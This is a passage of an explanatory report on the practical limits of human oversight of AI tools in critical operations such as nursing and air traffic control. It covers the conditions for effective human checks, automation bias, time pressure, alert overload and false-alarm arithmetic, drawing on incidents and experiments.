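# Practical limits on using AI tools in safety-critical work, and what they mean for human oversight

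## The argument for keeping a human in the loop

Critical operations are those in which a wrong or late decision can quickly cause death, injury or the loss of an essential service. Examples include emergency nursing, air traffic control, emergency dispatch and running a power grid. Organisations in these fields are adopting AI tools that predict, recommend, write or act, and no such tool is right every time. The usual remedy is human oversight, in which a person checks what the tool produces and steps in when it is wrong. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define oversight as people deliberately monitoring a system and intervening to reduce risk. They judge its effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe, so putting a person in front of a screen is not enough by itself.

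A case from Nevada shows that the person in the loop may have to refuse an order based on an automated alert. Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, was helping in the emergency department when an ambulance crew brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's electronic system flagged her for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection that needs early treatment. According to Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, published in February 2026, the nurse in charge of the shift told Hart to take her to a room at once, measure her vital signs and start intravenous fluids. According to an earlier account, the Manila Bulletin's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back*, the hospital's protocol called for a large dose immediately. Hart examined the woman and saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone.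 Her kidneys were not working well enough to handle that much fluid, which could have built up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead anyway because of the alert, but Hart refused. A physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine instead, to raise her blood pressure without adding fluid.

Hart was the operator, the person who uses the tool while doing the work. The hospital was the deployer, the organisation that puts the tool into use and directs the operator. The provider is the organisation that develops and supplies the tool. *Incident 1374* (2026), an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public register of AI failures, lists the developer of the sepsis model as unknown. The account of what happened is Hart's own. The hospital would not comment on a specific case and said only that AI supports its staff's judgement and does not supersede it. It is also unclear whether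 the flag was wrong, since the woman may well have had sepsis. The dangerous step was going from "possible sepsis" to "give fluids now", which the hospital's protocol called for.

### What the tool hands to the operator

The sepsis flag was an alert, which pointed to a possible problem and left the response open. A recommendation names an action. *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries* (Bach, Kristiansen and colleagues, 2023) describes one tool that makes recommendations, the Blood Utilization Calculator, which advises hospital staff on how many units of red blood cells a patient needs. A draft lacks only the operator's approval. An example is the clinical note that a listening tool writes from a conversation between doctor and patient. To check it, the doctor has to compare it with what the patient said, perhaps from memory. Other tools act without waiting for approval.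 *Scientific American* mentions systems that can adjust a patient's oxygen flow or reorder an emergency department's queue with little human input. The operator's job is then to notice when the machine is doing the wrong thing and stop it.

In practice these overlap. At St. Rose the software produced an alert, the protocol attached a treatment to it, and Hart received it as an order from a senior colleague. A deployer can greatly change the operator's task without modifying the software.

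With a human in the loop, the tool's output takes effect only after a person approves it, whereas with a human on the loop, the tool acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. An inattentive operator therefore holds up the work in the first arrangement, which is dangerous if a patient is deteriorating, and lets the action through in the second. A request for approval does not always put someone in the loop. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), discussing AI agents (software that carries out tasks over several steps), points out that an agent that asks after taking an irreversible step has only notified the person, and that someone who approves a general plan cannot catch an error in its details.

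Engineers have drawn finer distinctions than this since the 1970s. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remotely operated underwater vehicles, set out ten levels of automation, from a human who does everything to a computer that decides and acts without regard to the human. At level five, the computer carries out its choice if the person approves (human in the loop). At level six, it goes ahead unless the person stops it in time (human on the loop). *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) applied levels separately to gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A sepsis model automates much of the analysis but none of the treatment. More important here than the numbering, the 2000 paper points out that automation changes what people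 do as well as taking over some of it. The flag changed Hart's task from asking whether the patient might have sepsis to deciding whether to contradict a machine, a protocol and a charge nurse.

People can get that new task wrong in two opposite ways. One is automation bias, which includes two kinds of error under the definition by Mosier and colleagues, quoted in the hiring study *Michael is better than Mehmet*. In an error of commission, the person follows the machine's wrong advice, as Hart would have done by giving the fluids because of the flag. In an error of omission, the person overlooks a problem because the machine failed to detect it. Participants in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment with prescribing software, made both errors, acting on false alerts and missing dangerous prescriptions that the software had not flagged. The opposite failing is disuse, which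 means ignoring or switching off a tool, including when it is right. False alarms are a common cause. For example, a nurse who has stopped reading sepsis flags may miss a real case. A deployer that tells its staff to trust the tool less may correct automation bias but cause disuse.

### Six premises

The argument for human review is that every useful tool produces some wrong outputs, but these do harm only if they take effect. If a person examines each output and stops the wrong ones, few take effect, so a deployer can reasonably use a tool that would be too unreliable to run alone. The EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems, rests on similar reasoning.

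A good argument for keeping a human in the loop is that a person at the bedside has information the software lacks. Ziad Obermeyer, a professor of health policy at Berkeley, told Scientific American that the models mostly analyse electronic records, which leave out how a patient walks or answers questions, for example. Hart found the catheter by looking. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) also cite studies in which operators caught the errors of automated systems, although they describe the overall evidence as mixed.

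But the conclusion follows only if six things are true where the operator works:

1. The output reaches a person while there is still time to act.
2. That person has attention to spare for it.
3. The check fits the work closely enough for the person to carry it out.
4. The person can tell a wrong output from a right one.
5. The deployer allows the person to act on that judgement.
6. Nobody punishes the person for doing so.

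Small changes to Hart's case show why all six premises have to hold. The flag might have come up after the fluids had gone in. Hart might have been looking after several other patients and hung the bag without a proper look at this one. The department's routine might have had someone else start the fluids before any nurse examined her. A less experienced nurse might have seen the catheter and not known what it meant. The charge nurse's order might have been final, with no physician in earshot. Or Hart might have remembered a colleague who lost a job over a refusal, and kept quiet. Each change makes one premise false and can leave the other five true, and each time the woman gets the fluids. Meeting one premise does not make up for failing another, since training does not give a nurse more time, and authority to refuse does not help a nurse who has not noticed the mistake. Even in the real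 case the fifth premise nearly failed, because Hart could refuse the treatment but it took a physician, who happened to overhear, to order a different one.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the six conditions for the check to work holds for 90% of wrong outputs. If the failures are independent, all six conditions hold for 0.9⁶, or about 53%, of wrong outputs. Independence is unlikely, since a rushed operator is short of both time and attention. The check would work 90% of the time if the failures always coincided, and 40% of the time if no two ever did.

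Human checks can also add errors, because operators sometimes override outputs that are right. An override is an operator's decision to reject, change or stop what the tool recommends or does. Suppose a tool produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong. An operator who catches 53% of the errors stops about 27 and misses 23. If the operator also overrides 3% of the 950 right outputs, that adds about 29 new errors, for a total of 52, slightly more than the 50 there would be without the check. Real rates will differ from job to job, and a needless override may do less harm than a missed error. Gaube and colleagues warn that oversight can itself introduce errors, and they reserve the word "synergy" for the demanding case in which the person and the tool together do better than either would alone.

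Sterz and colleagues reach a similar list through philosophy. In their view, effective oversight takes four things, each necessary and together sufficient: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power means that some action open to the overseer would avert the harm. Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation and the remedy, self-control means being able to choose an action and carry it through, and fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk. Causal power roughly covers the premises about time and permission, and epistemic access covers telling right outputs from wrong ones. Self-control includes attention; their example is a job overseeing autonomous vehicles that is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. The six premises omit intentions and presuppose that the operator wants to prevent harm. This is a real gap, though probably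 a small one for nurses and controllers, and the premise about punishment partly covers it, since someone who wants to protect a patient may still comply out of fear.

The fourth premise has to meet an objection that Lisanne Bainbridge raised in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) quotes her point that organisations install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to make sure it is working. If the machine is better, it is hard to see on what grounds the operator could find it wrong. Hart's catheter suggests that the operator does not have to be better overall, but only needs relevant information that the machine does not have. This answer works for a nurse at the bedside, but much less well for somebody in a control room who has only the same data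 as the software.

### Checks that exist on paper

A check can fail on several of these counts and still look sound to an auditor. Job descriptions, sign-off boxes and logs show that a person approved each output, but seldom that the person had time to read it. Commenting on the EDPS (2026) checklist for human intervention in automated decisions, the law firm DLA Piper describes governance documents that keep a person "in the loop" while the real workflow gives that person little time. According to the checklist, the effectiveness of oversight depends on how an organisation designs and implements it in practice.

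Poland's public employment services, an example from outside critical operations, used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories, each with its own level of support. Client advisers had the authority to override it. According to the EDPS, those advisers also had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to use that authority, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides for fear of scrutiny from above. Human oversight existed formally, but at least three of the six premises were in doubt, namely attention, skill and permission.

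An ineffective human check can do more damage than an openly missing one, because other people rely on it. Gaube and colleagues call the result an illusion of control, in which the operator is responsible for preventing harm but lacks the means to do so. The promise of a human check is supposed to make an imperfect tool acceptable, but it can also reduce the pressure on the provider and the deployer to improve the tool. The EDPS warns that organisations may put less effort into testing a tool if they expect the operator to catch its defects, and gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. Its providers counted on oncologists to spot bad recommendations, but many of the doctors lacked the time, the tools or the understanding of the system to challenge them.

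### How little research has observed real operators

Researchers have rarely checked whether the premises hold in a given hospital or control room. In their 2023 systematic review, Bach and colleagues searched four databases for studies of people using AI in safety-critical industries. Of 640 articles, 24 met their criteria, which included a concrete AI system and the involvement of its users. Seventeen of the 24 were about healthcare. The studies had between 4 and 129 users, about 27 on average, and mostly measured subjective things such as trust and attitudes.

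The systems were also immature. Bach and colleagues graded them on the Technology Readiness Level scale, which runs from 1, for basic principles, to 9, for a system with a proven record in operation. None reached 9, four reached 8, and sixteen were at 3 or 4, which means a proof of concept or a laboratory test. The reviewers estimated the grades themselves and chose the lower level when in doubt. They also searched mainly for AI by name, so their review covers little of the decades of research on pilots and plant operators who worked with older automation.

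That review is now three years old, and hospitals have since put many more tools into daily use. Research on oversight has also grown, but more recent literature surveys find much the same gap. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, finds that most work on oversight either tests people on artificial checking tasks or stays conceptual, and that research on what overseers do in real settings is only beginning. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) likewise describes the typical study as short and laboratory-based. A short experiment can measure whether people spot a wrong output when that is their only task, but it is a poor guide to what they do in the tenth hour of a shift, with a queue waiting and a supervisor who wants the protocol followed.

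## Time to decide and the effects of time pressure

The first premise, that the output reaches a person in time, raises two questions that people often confuse. One is whether anyone could make the decision before it is too late, and the other is how good the decision is when time is short. Even a skilled air traffic controller can do nothing with a warning that arrives two seconds before a collision. A pathologist who has ten seconds to look at a tissue image can give an answer, but it may be poor or come mostly from the computer. The nuclear industry has a detailed test for whether a decision is possible in the time available. The evidence on the quality of hurried decisions comes from experiments whose results seem to contradict each other.

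### The test for nuclear plant operators

In 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama damaged the cables of safety equipment and of its backup. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) then required plants to protect one from a fire in the other, using fire barriers, or distance combined with detectors and automatic fire suppression. Some plants instead relied on people, for example to walk to a valve and turn it by hand if a fire disabled its controls. In 2002 an industry representative told the NRC that this practice was widespread, and much of it had no approval. The NRC therefore had to decide when manual action was an acceptable substitute for physical protection. Deployers of AI tools face a similar problem when they rely on people to compensate for the tools' errors.

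The NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (NUREG-1852, 2007) sets out the resulting test, which compares the time available with the time required. Time available runs from the cue for an action to when harm follows if nobody acts. Time required covers diagnosis (working out that the action is necessary and deciding to take it) and implementation, which includes fetching equipment, walking to the right place, doing the job and checking that it worked.

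The NRC distinguishes feasible actions from reliable ones. An action is feasible if a crew can complete it in the time available, and reliable if different crews can do so repeatedly, under somewhat varying conditions, with a high success rate. If a crew succeeds in only one of three attempts, the action is feasible but too unreliable to depend on.

What turns a feasible action into a reliable one, as far as time is concerned, is a margin:

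time available > time required + margin for uncertainty

The margin has to cover what a drill leaves out. A real fire may spread faster than the analysts assumed. The operator may meet smoke, a locked door or a stiff handwheel, or may be on the far side of the plant when the alarm sounds. People also differ in strength, memory and how they react to pressure. The NRC wants enough time left over to recover from a slip at the start.

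An operator who works with an AI tool needs time to notice the output, understand the situation, check the tool's advice against it, decide, and act. Suppose 10 minutes are available. Noticing takes 1 minute, understanding 3, checking the advice 2, and deciding and acting 3, for a total of 9 minutes. If the case is unusual and understanding takes twice as long, the total is 12 minutes, and the operator runs out of time despite doing nothing wrong.

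Average times are therefore a poor basis for approving a human check. In this example, if the other steps go to plan, the operator is late whenever understanding takes more than 4 minutes. If that happens in one case out of five, the check fails in those cases, which are likely to be the unusual ones where the tool is also more likely to be wrong.

An AI tool can change both the time available for a decision and the time needed to make it. A model that predicts trouble earlier adds to the time available, and a good summary can help the operator understand the situation faster. But the tool also adds a step, because the operator has to check its advice. In the example, this check takes 2 minutes, so the tool has to save at least that much time elsewhere to avoid slowing the decision. The check is also the easiest step for an operator who is running late to skip, because the work can continue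 without it, and a wrong output then goes through with the operator's approval.

The deadline for a decision depends on how the human oversees the tool. With a human in the loop, the condition of the patient or aircraft sets the deadline. With a human on the loop, the deadline is the last moment when someone can undo what the tool has done, which may come much sooner. Time that a request spends waiting behind others also reduces the time available to decide.

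Before a nuclear plant relies on an action that staff would take during a fire, at least one established crew, chosen at random, has to carry it out with the minimum number of staff and the normal procedures. The NRC does not accept a calculation on paper instead. The people assigned to the action should have no other duties during the fire, such as serving in the fire brigade. Few nurses or controllers are free of other duties when they check an AI tool.

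If the crew is too slow, the plant can store the equipment where people will need it, or divide the work among more staff, and try again. It can also argue that its estimate of the time available was too cautious. If neither approach works, it has to replace the human action with a barrier or automatic suppression. This is a real test because the plant may have to give up on the human action. A deployer that has already decided to have a person in the loop, and then asks how to make the arrangement work, has no equivalent test.

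NUREG-1852 is guidance on physical work outside the control room after a fire, so it applies to AI tools only by analogy. The time scales also differ. The NRC accepts that its pass-or-fail method may not produce an answer when a complicated action has to fit into tens of minutes at most, because the uncertainty is too large compared with any margin. Many decisions in an emergency department or a control tower must be made in less time than that.

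### Twenty seconds at Reagan National

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional airliner collided half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard both aircraft. An automated conflict alert had warned the control tower. The alert came from conventional automation, not AI, but as with any alert, the controller had to understand it, decide and act before time ran out.

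This timeline comes from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigators' full analysis, which Homendy (2026) gave to the US Senate in *The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*.

| Time before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 2 minutes | The controller tells the helicopter crew about the airliner. The crew reports it in sight and gets permission to keep clear of it by eye. |
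| About 90 seconds | The number of aircraft on the controller's frequency rises to 12. |
| About 21 seconds | The conflict alert is audible on the tower's radio transmissions. |
| About 20 seconds | The controller asks the helicopter crew whether they have the airliner in sight. |
| About 17 seconds | The controller tells the crew to pass behind it. Someone in the helicopter presses a microphone key at that moment, which blocks the words "pass behind that". |
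| About 6 seconds | The helicopter's instructor tells the pilot to move left. |

The controller spoke less than two seconds after the alert became audible, so little of the available time went to noticing the conflict. He recalled seeing it during his own scan, so it is unclear how much the alert helped. In general, though, an alert can save a lot of detection time. Homendy cites a study by Crutchfield and colleagues (2021) in which expert tower controllers took an average of 14 to 204 seconds to detect an abnormal event, depending on the event. Most of that range is longer than the time between the alert and the collision.

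An alert helps only with noticing a problem, and several of the later steps here happened outside the tower. The controller had to choose an instruction and say it, a crew had to hear and understand it, and an aircraft had to change course. About 14 seconds passed between the controller's question and the instructor's words to the pilot. Even then, the instructor seems to have misread the reason for the call, since he told the pilot that the controller was probably asking because the helicopter was out towards the middle of the river. An estimate of the time required will be too low if it counts only the operator's own reactions.

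The NTSB found that 20 seconds could have been enough to avert the collision if the controller had issued a safety alert to either crew, because that crew could have acted at once. Federal procedures prescribe this alert for aircraft that are dangerously close. It gives the pilot the other aircraft's position and an action to take, and ends with the word "immediately".

By the NRC's definitions, the finding suggests that a rescue was feasible but does not show that it was reliable. The shortage of time made a worse decision more likely. Two minutes earlier, the controller had heard the helicopter crew say that they had the airliner in sight, and relying on pilots in this way had worked many times before. He had taken part in or handled 29 radio transmissions in those two minutes. A safety alert requires a location, a distance and an instruction, whereas asking "do you have that C-R-J in sight?"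 requires almost no preparation. The investigators thought that he asked the question because it took less mental effort at a moment when he had little to spare.

Wilson (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, told the board that the alert looked and sounded the same however serious the conflict was. It also went off so often at this airport that the investigators worried about controllers becoming desensitised to it. An alert that showed the severity would have shortened the time controllers needed to understand the conflict.

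Acting earlier would have helped more. According to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), a collision-avoidance system that received position broadcasts from nearby aircraft could have alerted the airliner's crew directly 59 seconds before impact, nearly three times as long as the tower had. The airliner's existing system worked as designed, but at such a low altitude it does not give pilots instructions to climb or descend. The board also found that the official helicopter route ran directly beneath an approach path for airliners, without enough protection against a collision. A safer route would have removed the need for last-second action. Planning tools such as SMART in US air traffic control are also meant to move decisions to an earlier stage.

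### What haste does to the quality of a decision

In many jobs the operator has time to answer, but a hurried operator may simply accept the machine's answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested this on 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience. The experts estimated what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. Pathologists do this routinely because some genetic tests need a minimum share of tumour cells to be reliable.

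Each expert judged 20 images alone. Two weeks later, they judged the same images again with an AI estimate on the screen. In both rounds, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI was a working model that the researchers had trained. It was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

The AI made the experts more accurate on average. Their mean error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with the countdown. Experts who used the AI under the countdown were therefore slightly more accurate, on average, than experts who worked without the AI or the countdown.

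Some harm does not appear in the averages. The researchers used 25% tumour cells, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing, as a dividing line. In 38 of 560 estimates, or about 7%, an expert had been on the correct side of the line alone but moved to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate. The 560 include cases in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, so experts who were right and then saw wrong advice must have changed sides more than 7% of the time. In another 29 cases, the AI's estimate led an expert to move from the wrong side to the correct one. On this measure, switching to agree with the AI therefore did slightly more harm than good, although the estimates improved overall.

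The countdown made no difference to the number of reversals, with 19 in 280 estimates under time pressure and 19 in 280 without it. But it did increase how far the experts moved towards the AI. The usual measure of this is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates 20%, the AI's figure is 40%, and the pathologist settles on 30%, the weight of advice is (30 − 20) ÷ (40 − 20) = 0.5. The score is 0 for ignoring the advice and 1 for adopting it completely. Rosbach and colleagues report an average of 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.017).

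The same example shows how reliance can rise without producing more reversals. The pathologist's final estimate is 29.6% at a weight of 0.48 and 30.8% at 0.54. If the true figure is below 25%, both estimates are wrong, and the countdown has added about one point to the error. A shift that small will only occasionally move an estimate across the 25% threshold. The countdown may also cause more reversals that 19 cases in each group were too few to reveal. Errors in the reversed cases averaged 27.8 points under time pressure and 19.4 without it, but with so few cases and such a wide spread, this is only weak evidence that time pressure makes those errors larger.

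The 0.48 and 0.54 also call for caution. To keep every score between 0 and 1, the researchers used a version of the formula that ignores the direction of movement. A pathologist who starts at 20%, sees advice of 40% and goes down to 10% gets −0.5 under the original formula but +0.25 under theirs. No group judged the images twice without the AI, so nobody knows how much the experts' answers would have shifted over two weeks anyway. Hurried estimates probably vary more, and some of the increase could be random variation. A separate statistical model that does account for direction gave a similar result, with the AI's figure having a weight of 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it. Experienced experts relied on the AI less.

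A trauma team has less control over its time than a pathologist does. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 12 simulated cases, based on real injured children, to 35 participants (surgeons and emergency and critical care staff) from six US health systems. A voice described each patient over about a minute and a half, as an ambulance crew and a bedside examiner would. Participants had until 30 seconds after the voice stopped to decide, among other things, whether the child needed a blood transfusion and whether they needed brain surgery.

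In three of the cases, the participants had no support. In three more, a display collected the important findings as they came in and marked the abnormal ones. In the remaining six, the display also showed a recommendation on each of the two treatments at the end. The researchers simulated the AI and deliberately made a quarter of its recommendations wrong.

Participants' odds of deciding correctly were 1.8 times as high with information and recommendations as with no support (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). With information alone, the odds were 1.26 times as high as with no support, but this difference was not statistically significant (0.79 to 1.98), so the information may have had no effect or may have helped a great deal. The two displays also did not differ significantly from each other. The experiment is therefore good evidence that information and recommendations together helped,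 but weak evidence that the recommendations made the difference.

Other results in the study add to that doubt. In 134 of the 408 decisions where a recommendation was due, the participant had answered and moved on to the next case before it appeared. Whether a recommendation was right or wrong had no detectable effect on accuracy, which is odd if people were benefiting from its content. Participants also chose some final answers while the voice was still speaking, before they could have seen any recommendation. These answers were correct 64% of the time when a recommendation was due and 55% of the time when the display showed only information, although the two displays were the same up to that point. Part of this gap may come from the count itself, since it excludes early answers that participants corrected after seeing the recommendation. Chance may explain some of the rest.

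Participants ran out of time in only 8 of 816 decisions. They tended to decide early, and in about half of all decisions they chose before hearing any findings from the physical examination. They seldom changed their minds afterward. When a correct recommendation appeared after a participant had chosen wrongly, the participant switched to the right answer in 15 decisions and kept the wrong one in 51. The designer of such a tool therefore has to choose between an early recommendation, which rests on less information and is more likely to be wrong, and a late one, which may arrive after the team has made up its mind.

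### Why the experiments disagree

Mastrianni and colleagues put all their participants under time pressure, so their results cannot show whether pressure made people rely on the AI more or less. Studies that varied the time available have found effects in both directions. Rosbach and colleagues cite Rice and colleagues (2008), who found that people relied more on automation when time was short, and Rieger and Manzey (2022), who found that they relied on it less.

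The order in which people get the advice could account for much of this. Mastrianni and colleagues compare three experiments with non-experts. Rastogi and colleagues showed participants the AI's prediction at the start, and those with more time were better at moving away from wrong predictions. Cao and colleagues had participants decide before seeing the AI's recommendation, and more time made them more likely to accept it. Haste appears to increase reliance on AI in one experiment and reduce it in the other, but both results make sense if haste makes people stick with whatever answer they have first, whether it came from the AI or from themselves.

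The two medical experiments fit this explanation fairly well. Rosbach's pathologists could see the AI's figure while they worked on the second round, and the countdown pushed them towards it. Mastrianni's trauma staff had usually formed a view before the recommendation came, and most of them kept it. But neither team varied whether the advice came before or after people formed a view, so this explanation is after the fact.

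In an experiment by Swaroop and colleagues on choosing medication, participants under time pressure who saw the AI's recommendation first answered faster than those who saw it after an initial decision, and were about as accurate. Deciding before seeing the AI's answer may therefore not always suit people in a hurry. If the time available is barely longer than the time required, the operator may not be able to make an independent judgement first.

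Another reason for the disagreement is that the value of advice depends on what the person could have done without it. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026), 393 people had either 10 or 30 minutes to read documents of mixed reliability and write a reasoned decision about a civic problem. Some could use an AI chatbot from the start, some only in the last third of the time, and some not at all. People who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays when they had 10 minutes. When they had 30 minutes, they wrote worse essays than people who began on their own, and they also remembered less of the documents.

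The people who started alone benefited from the extra 20 minutes, while those who started with the chatbot gained very little. Writing an essay is very different from treating a trauma patient, but the pattern probably carries over to some extent. Relying more on imperfect advice is reasonable when people have no time to examine the evidence, because the advice may still be better than a guess. But when they have time, they can end up following the same advice instead of examining the evidence themselves, which would have been better. An experiment that measures only how often people follow the AI cannot distinguish these two situations.

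Even within a single experiment, the conclusion can depend on how reliance is measured. Rosbach's results are evidence that time pressure increases reliance if it is measured by the weight of advice, but that time pressure makes no difference if reliance is measured by reversals. Researchers have also created time pressure in different ways. A ten-second countdown on each image is easy to set up online, but as Rosbach and colleagues point out, pathologists at work feel pressure from the number of cases still to do, and can choose to spend longer on a difficult case, leaving less time for the others.

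Giving people more time does not guarantee they will use it to check the AI. Johnson (2026), in *Raising the Stakes*, had 52 online participants diagnose a made-up disease in pictures of block-shaped creatures, with advice from an AI that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases. One group believed the disease was mild and that a small bonus depended on their accuracy. The other group believed it was life-threatening and that they could lose a bonus three times as large. The second group took longer over each decision when they had the AI's advice, but accepted more of its errors.

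Johnson also looked at cases where a participant had been right without the AI and the AI was wrong. In the low-stakes group, the odds that participants kept their correct answer tripled with each standard deviation of extra time they took. In the high-stakes group, extra time made almost no difference. The participants were not doctors, and people tend to spend longer on cases they find hard, so the extra time may not have caused either result. Still, nurses and controllers work with high stakes all the time, and it would be risky for a deployer to assume that an operator who takes longer over a decision is checking the tool's advice more carefully.

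## How many alerts and machines one operator can watch

Most of the experiments on time pressure gave people one case at a time, but a nurse, controller or security analyst usually has other work that competes with every alert for attention. The second premise in the case for human review is that the operator has attention to spare for the tool's output. A deployer can partly test this before buying a tool by estimating how many outputs will arrive, how many will be right, how long each takes to check and how many people will share the work.

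### Why an accurate tool can produce mostly false alerts

The positive predictive value of a tool is the share of its alerts that are correct:

positive predictive value = true alerts ÷ (true alerts + false alerts)

The number of alerts a tool produces depends on its sensitivity (the share of real cases it flags), its specificity (the share of people without the condition it leaves unflagged), and how common the condition is, which has nothing to do with the software.

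Suppose a hospital tool screens 1,000 patients a day for a condition that 1% of them have. The tool has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. Of the 10 patients with the condition, it flags 9. Of the 990 without it, it wrongly flags 5%, or about 50. Staff receive about 59 alerts, of which about 15% are correct. If each alert takes five minutes to check, staff spend nearly five hours a day checking them.

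This tool classifies 95% of patients correctly, and the provider can truthfully advertise that figure, but 85% of the alerts the nurse has to handle are wrong. If 10% of the patients had the condition, the tool would produce 90 true alerts and 45 false ones, so two thirds of its alerts would be right. A deployer that moves a tool from intensive care to general wards, where fewer patients have the condition, should therefore expect a larger share of false alerts even if the software works as before.

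Ignoring such alerts can be reasonable for the nurse. In the example, staff spend about 33 minutes checking for every real case they find, which takes time from other patients who certainly need care. A nurse who receives six alerts in a shift should expect about one to be right, and on more than a third of such shifts all six will be false. Most of the time nothing bad happens when the nurse ignores an alert, which reinforces the habit.

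Ignoring the alerts is dangerous for patients. A flagged patient is about 15 times as likely to have the condition as the average patient on the ward, so the alerts are informative even though most are wrong. If staff ignore them all, nine patients a day lose the chance of early treatment. Finding one case takes 33 minutes of nursing time, which is worthwhile for a condition like sepsis. Telling nurses to take alerts more seriously does not free the five hours a day this requires. Only the deployer can do that, by assigning more staff or removing other duties.

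The deployer may also be able to make the tool stricter, so that it flags fewer patients. Here are invented figures for the same 1,000 patients:

| | Original setting | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 70% |
| Specificity | 95% | 99% |
| True alerts per day | 9 | 7 |
| False alerts per day | about 50 | about 10 |
| Positive predictive value | 15% | 41% |
| Time to check every alert | 4.9 hours | 1.4 hours |

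If staff check every alert, the stricter setting misses three patients a day, compared with one at the original setting. If they have time for only half of the alerts at the original setting and cannot tell which half to choose, they find 4.5 of the 10 patients on average, compared with 7 at the stricter setting. The original setting finds more patients only if staff check more than 78% of its alerts. In practice a nurse can often dismiss some alerts at a glance, which helps the original setting. But a deployer that compares tools by sensitivity alone is assuming that staff check every alert.

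### Alert loads in hospitals and security centres

Real figures can be much worse than those in the example. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites Burdick and colleagues (2023), who put the share of invalid alarms in clinical settings at between 85% and 99.4%. The positive predictive value is therefore between 0.6% and 15%, which places the invented hospital at the favourable end of the range. In intensive care, nurses face as many as 350 alarms per bed per day, or one every four minutes (Cvach, 2012). Conklin and colleagues also cite Drew and colleagues (2014) and Bonafide and colleagues (2015) as evidence that false alarms measurably slow the response to real events. Many clinical alarms come from conventional monitors rather than AI, so these figures describe the other alarms competing with an AI alert more than the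 quality of the AI.

Security operations centres, where analysts watch an organisation's networks for attacks, have a similar problem. According to a 2023 report by Vectra AI, teams receive an average of 4,484 alerts a day, cannot deal with 67% of them, and report that 83% are false positives. Vectra AI sells software for detecting attacks, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. If the figures are roughly right, a team receives about 760 real alerts a day and would leave about 510 of them unexamined if it chose which alerts to examine at random.

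According to research cited by Conklin and colleagues, analysts learn which kinds of alert usually have a harmless local explanation and ignore those. This saves a lot of time, but an attack that triggers one of those kinds of alert will probably get through.

Positive predictive value also doesn't measure whether anyone can act on a correct alert. Conklin and colleagues describe a submarine technician who operates the combat systems and also has to monitor a cybersecurity display for a network of nearly a thousand nodes. The display lists a rootkit (malicious software that hides itself) alongside a notice that a printer's firmware is out of date. The crew can fix some of the problems, others have to wait for a depot, and some alerts never clear because of how the system was installed. The printer alert is correct, but it takes attention from the rootkit just as a false alert would.

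The technician's workload is also highest in shallow or crowded waters, where an intrusion would do the most damage. This example is a use case for a design that adapts review to workload, not a measurement of real crews.

### How many alarms are too many

The process industries, such as oil refining and chemicals, have benchmarks for the number of alarms one operator can handle. The best known are ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation, and EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of equipment users based in Britain. Both accept an average of about one alarm every ten minutes, or roughly 150 a day, in normal operation. ISA-18.2 puts the most an operator can manage at about two every ten minutes, and both treat more than ten in ten minutes as a sign of trouble.

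If alarms sounded at Cvach's upper figure, a nurse with two intensive care beds would hear one about every two minutes, five times the acceptable rate for a refinery. The comparison is rough because a refinery alarm is supposed to mean that the operator must act, whereas a nurse may be able to silence a bedside alarm in seconds.

A benchmark for the number of alarms needs to come with an estimate of how long each one takes to handle. At one alarm every ten minutes, an operator who needs 30 seconds for each spends 5% of their time on alarms. If each alarm requires a five-minute check of an AI tool's reasoning, the same rate takes half of their time. A deployer that adds an AI explanation to every alarm and expects the operator to read it can overload the operator even if the number of alarms stays the same.

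### Experiments with alarm support

Two experiments in a simulated control room tested whether better support helps. In *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025), 92 participants, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, ran a simulated formaldehyde plant while the researchers introduced three faults. The third set off a flood of alarms. One group received all the alarms, while a second had a system that filtered out the less critical ones.

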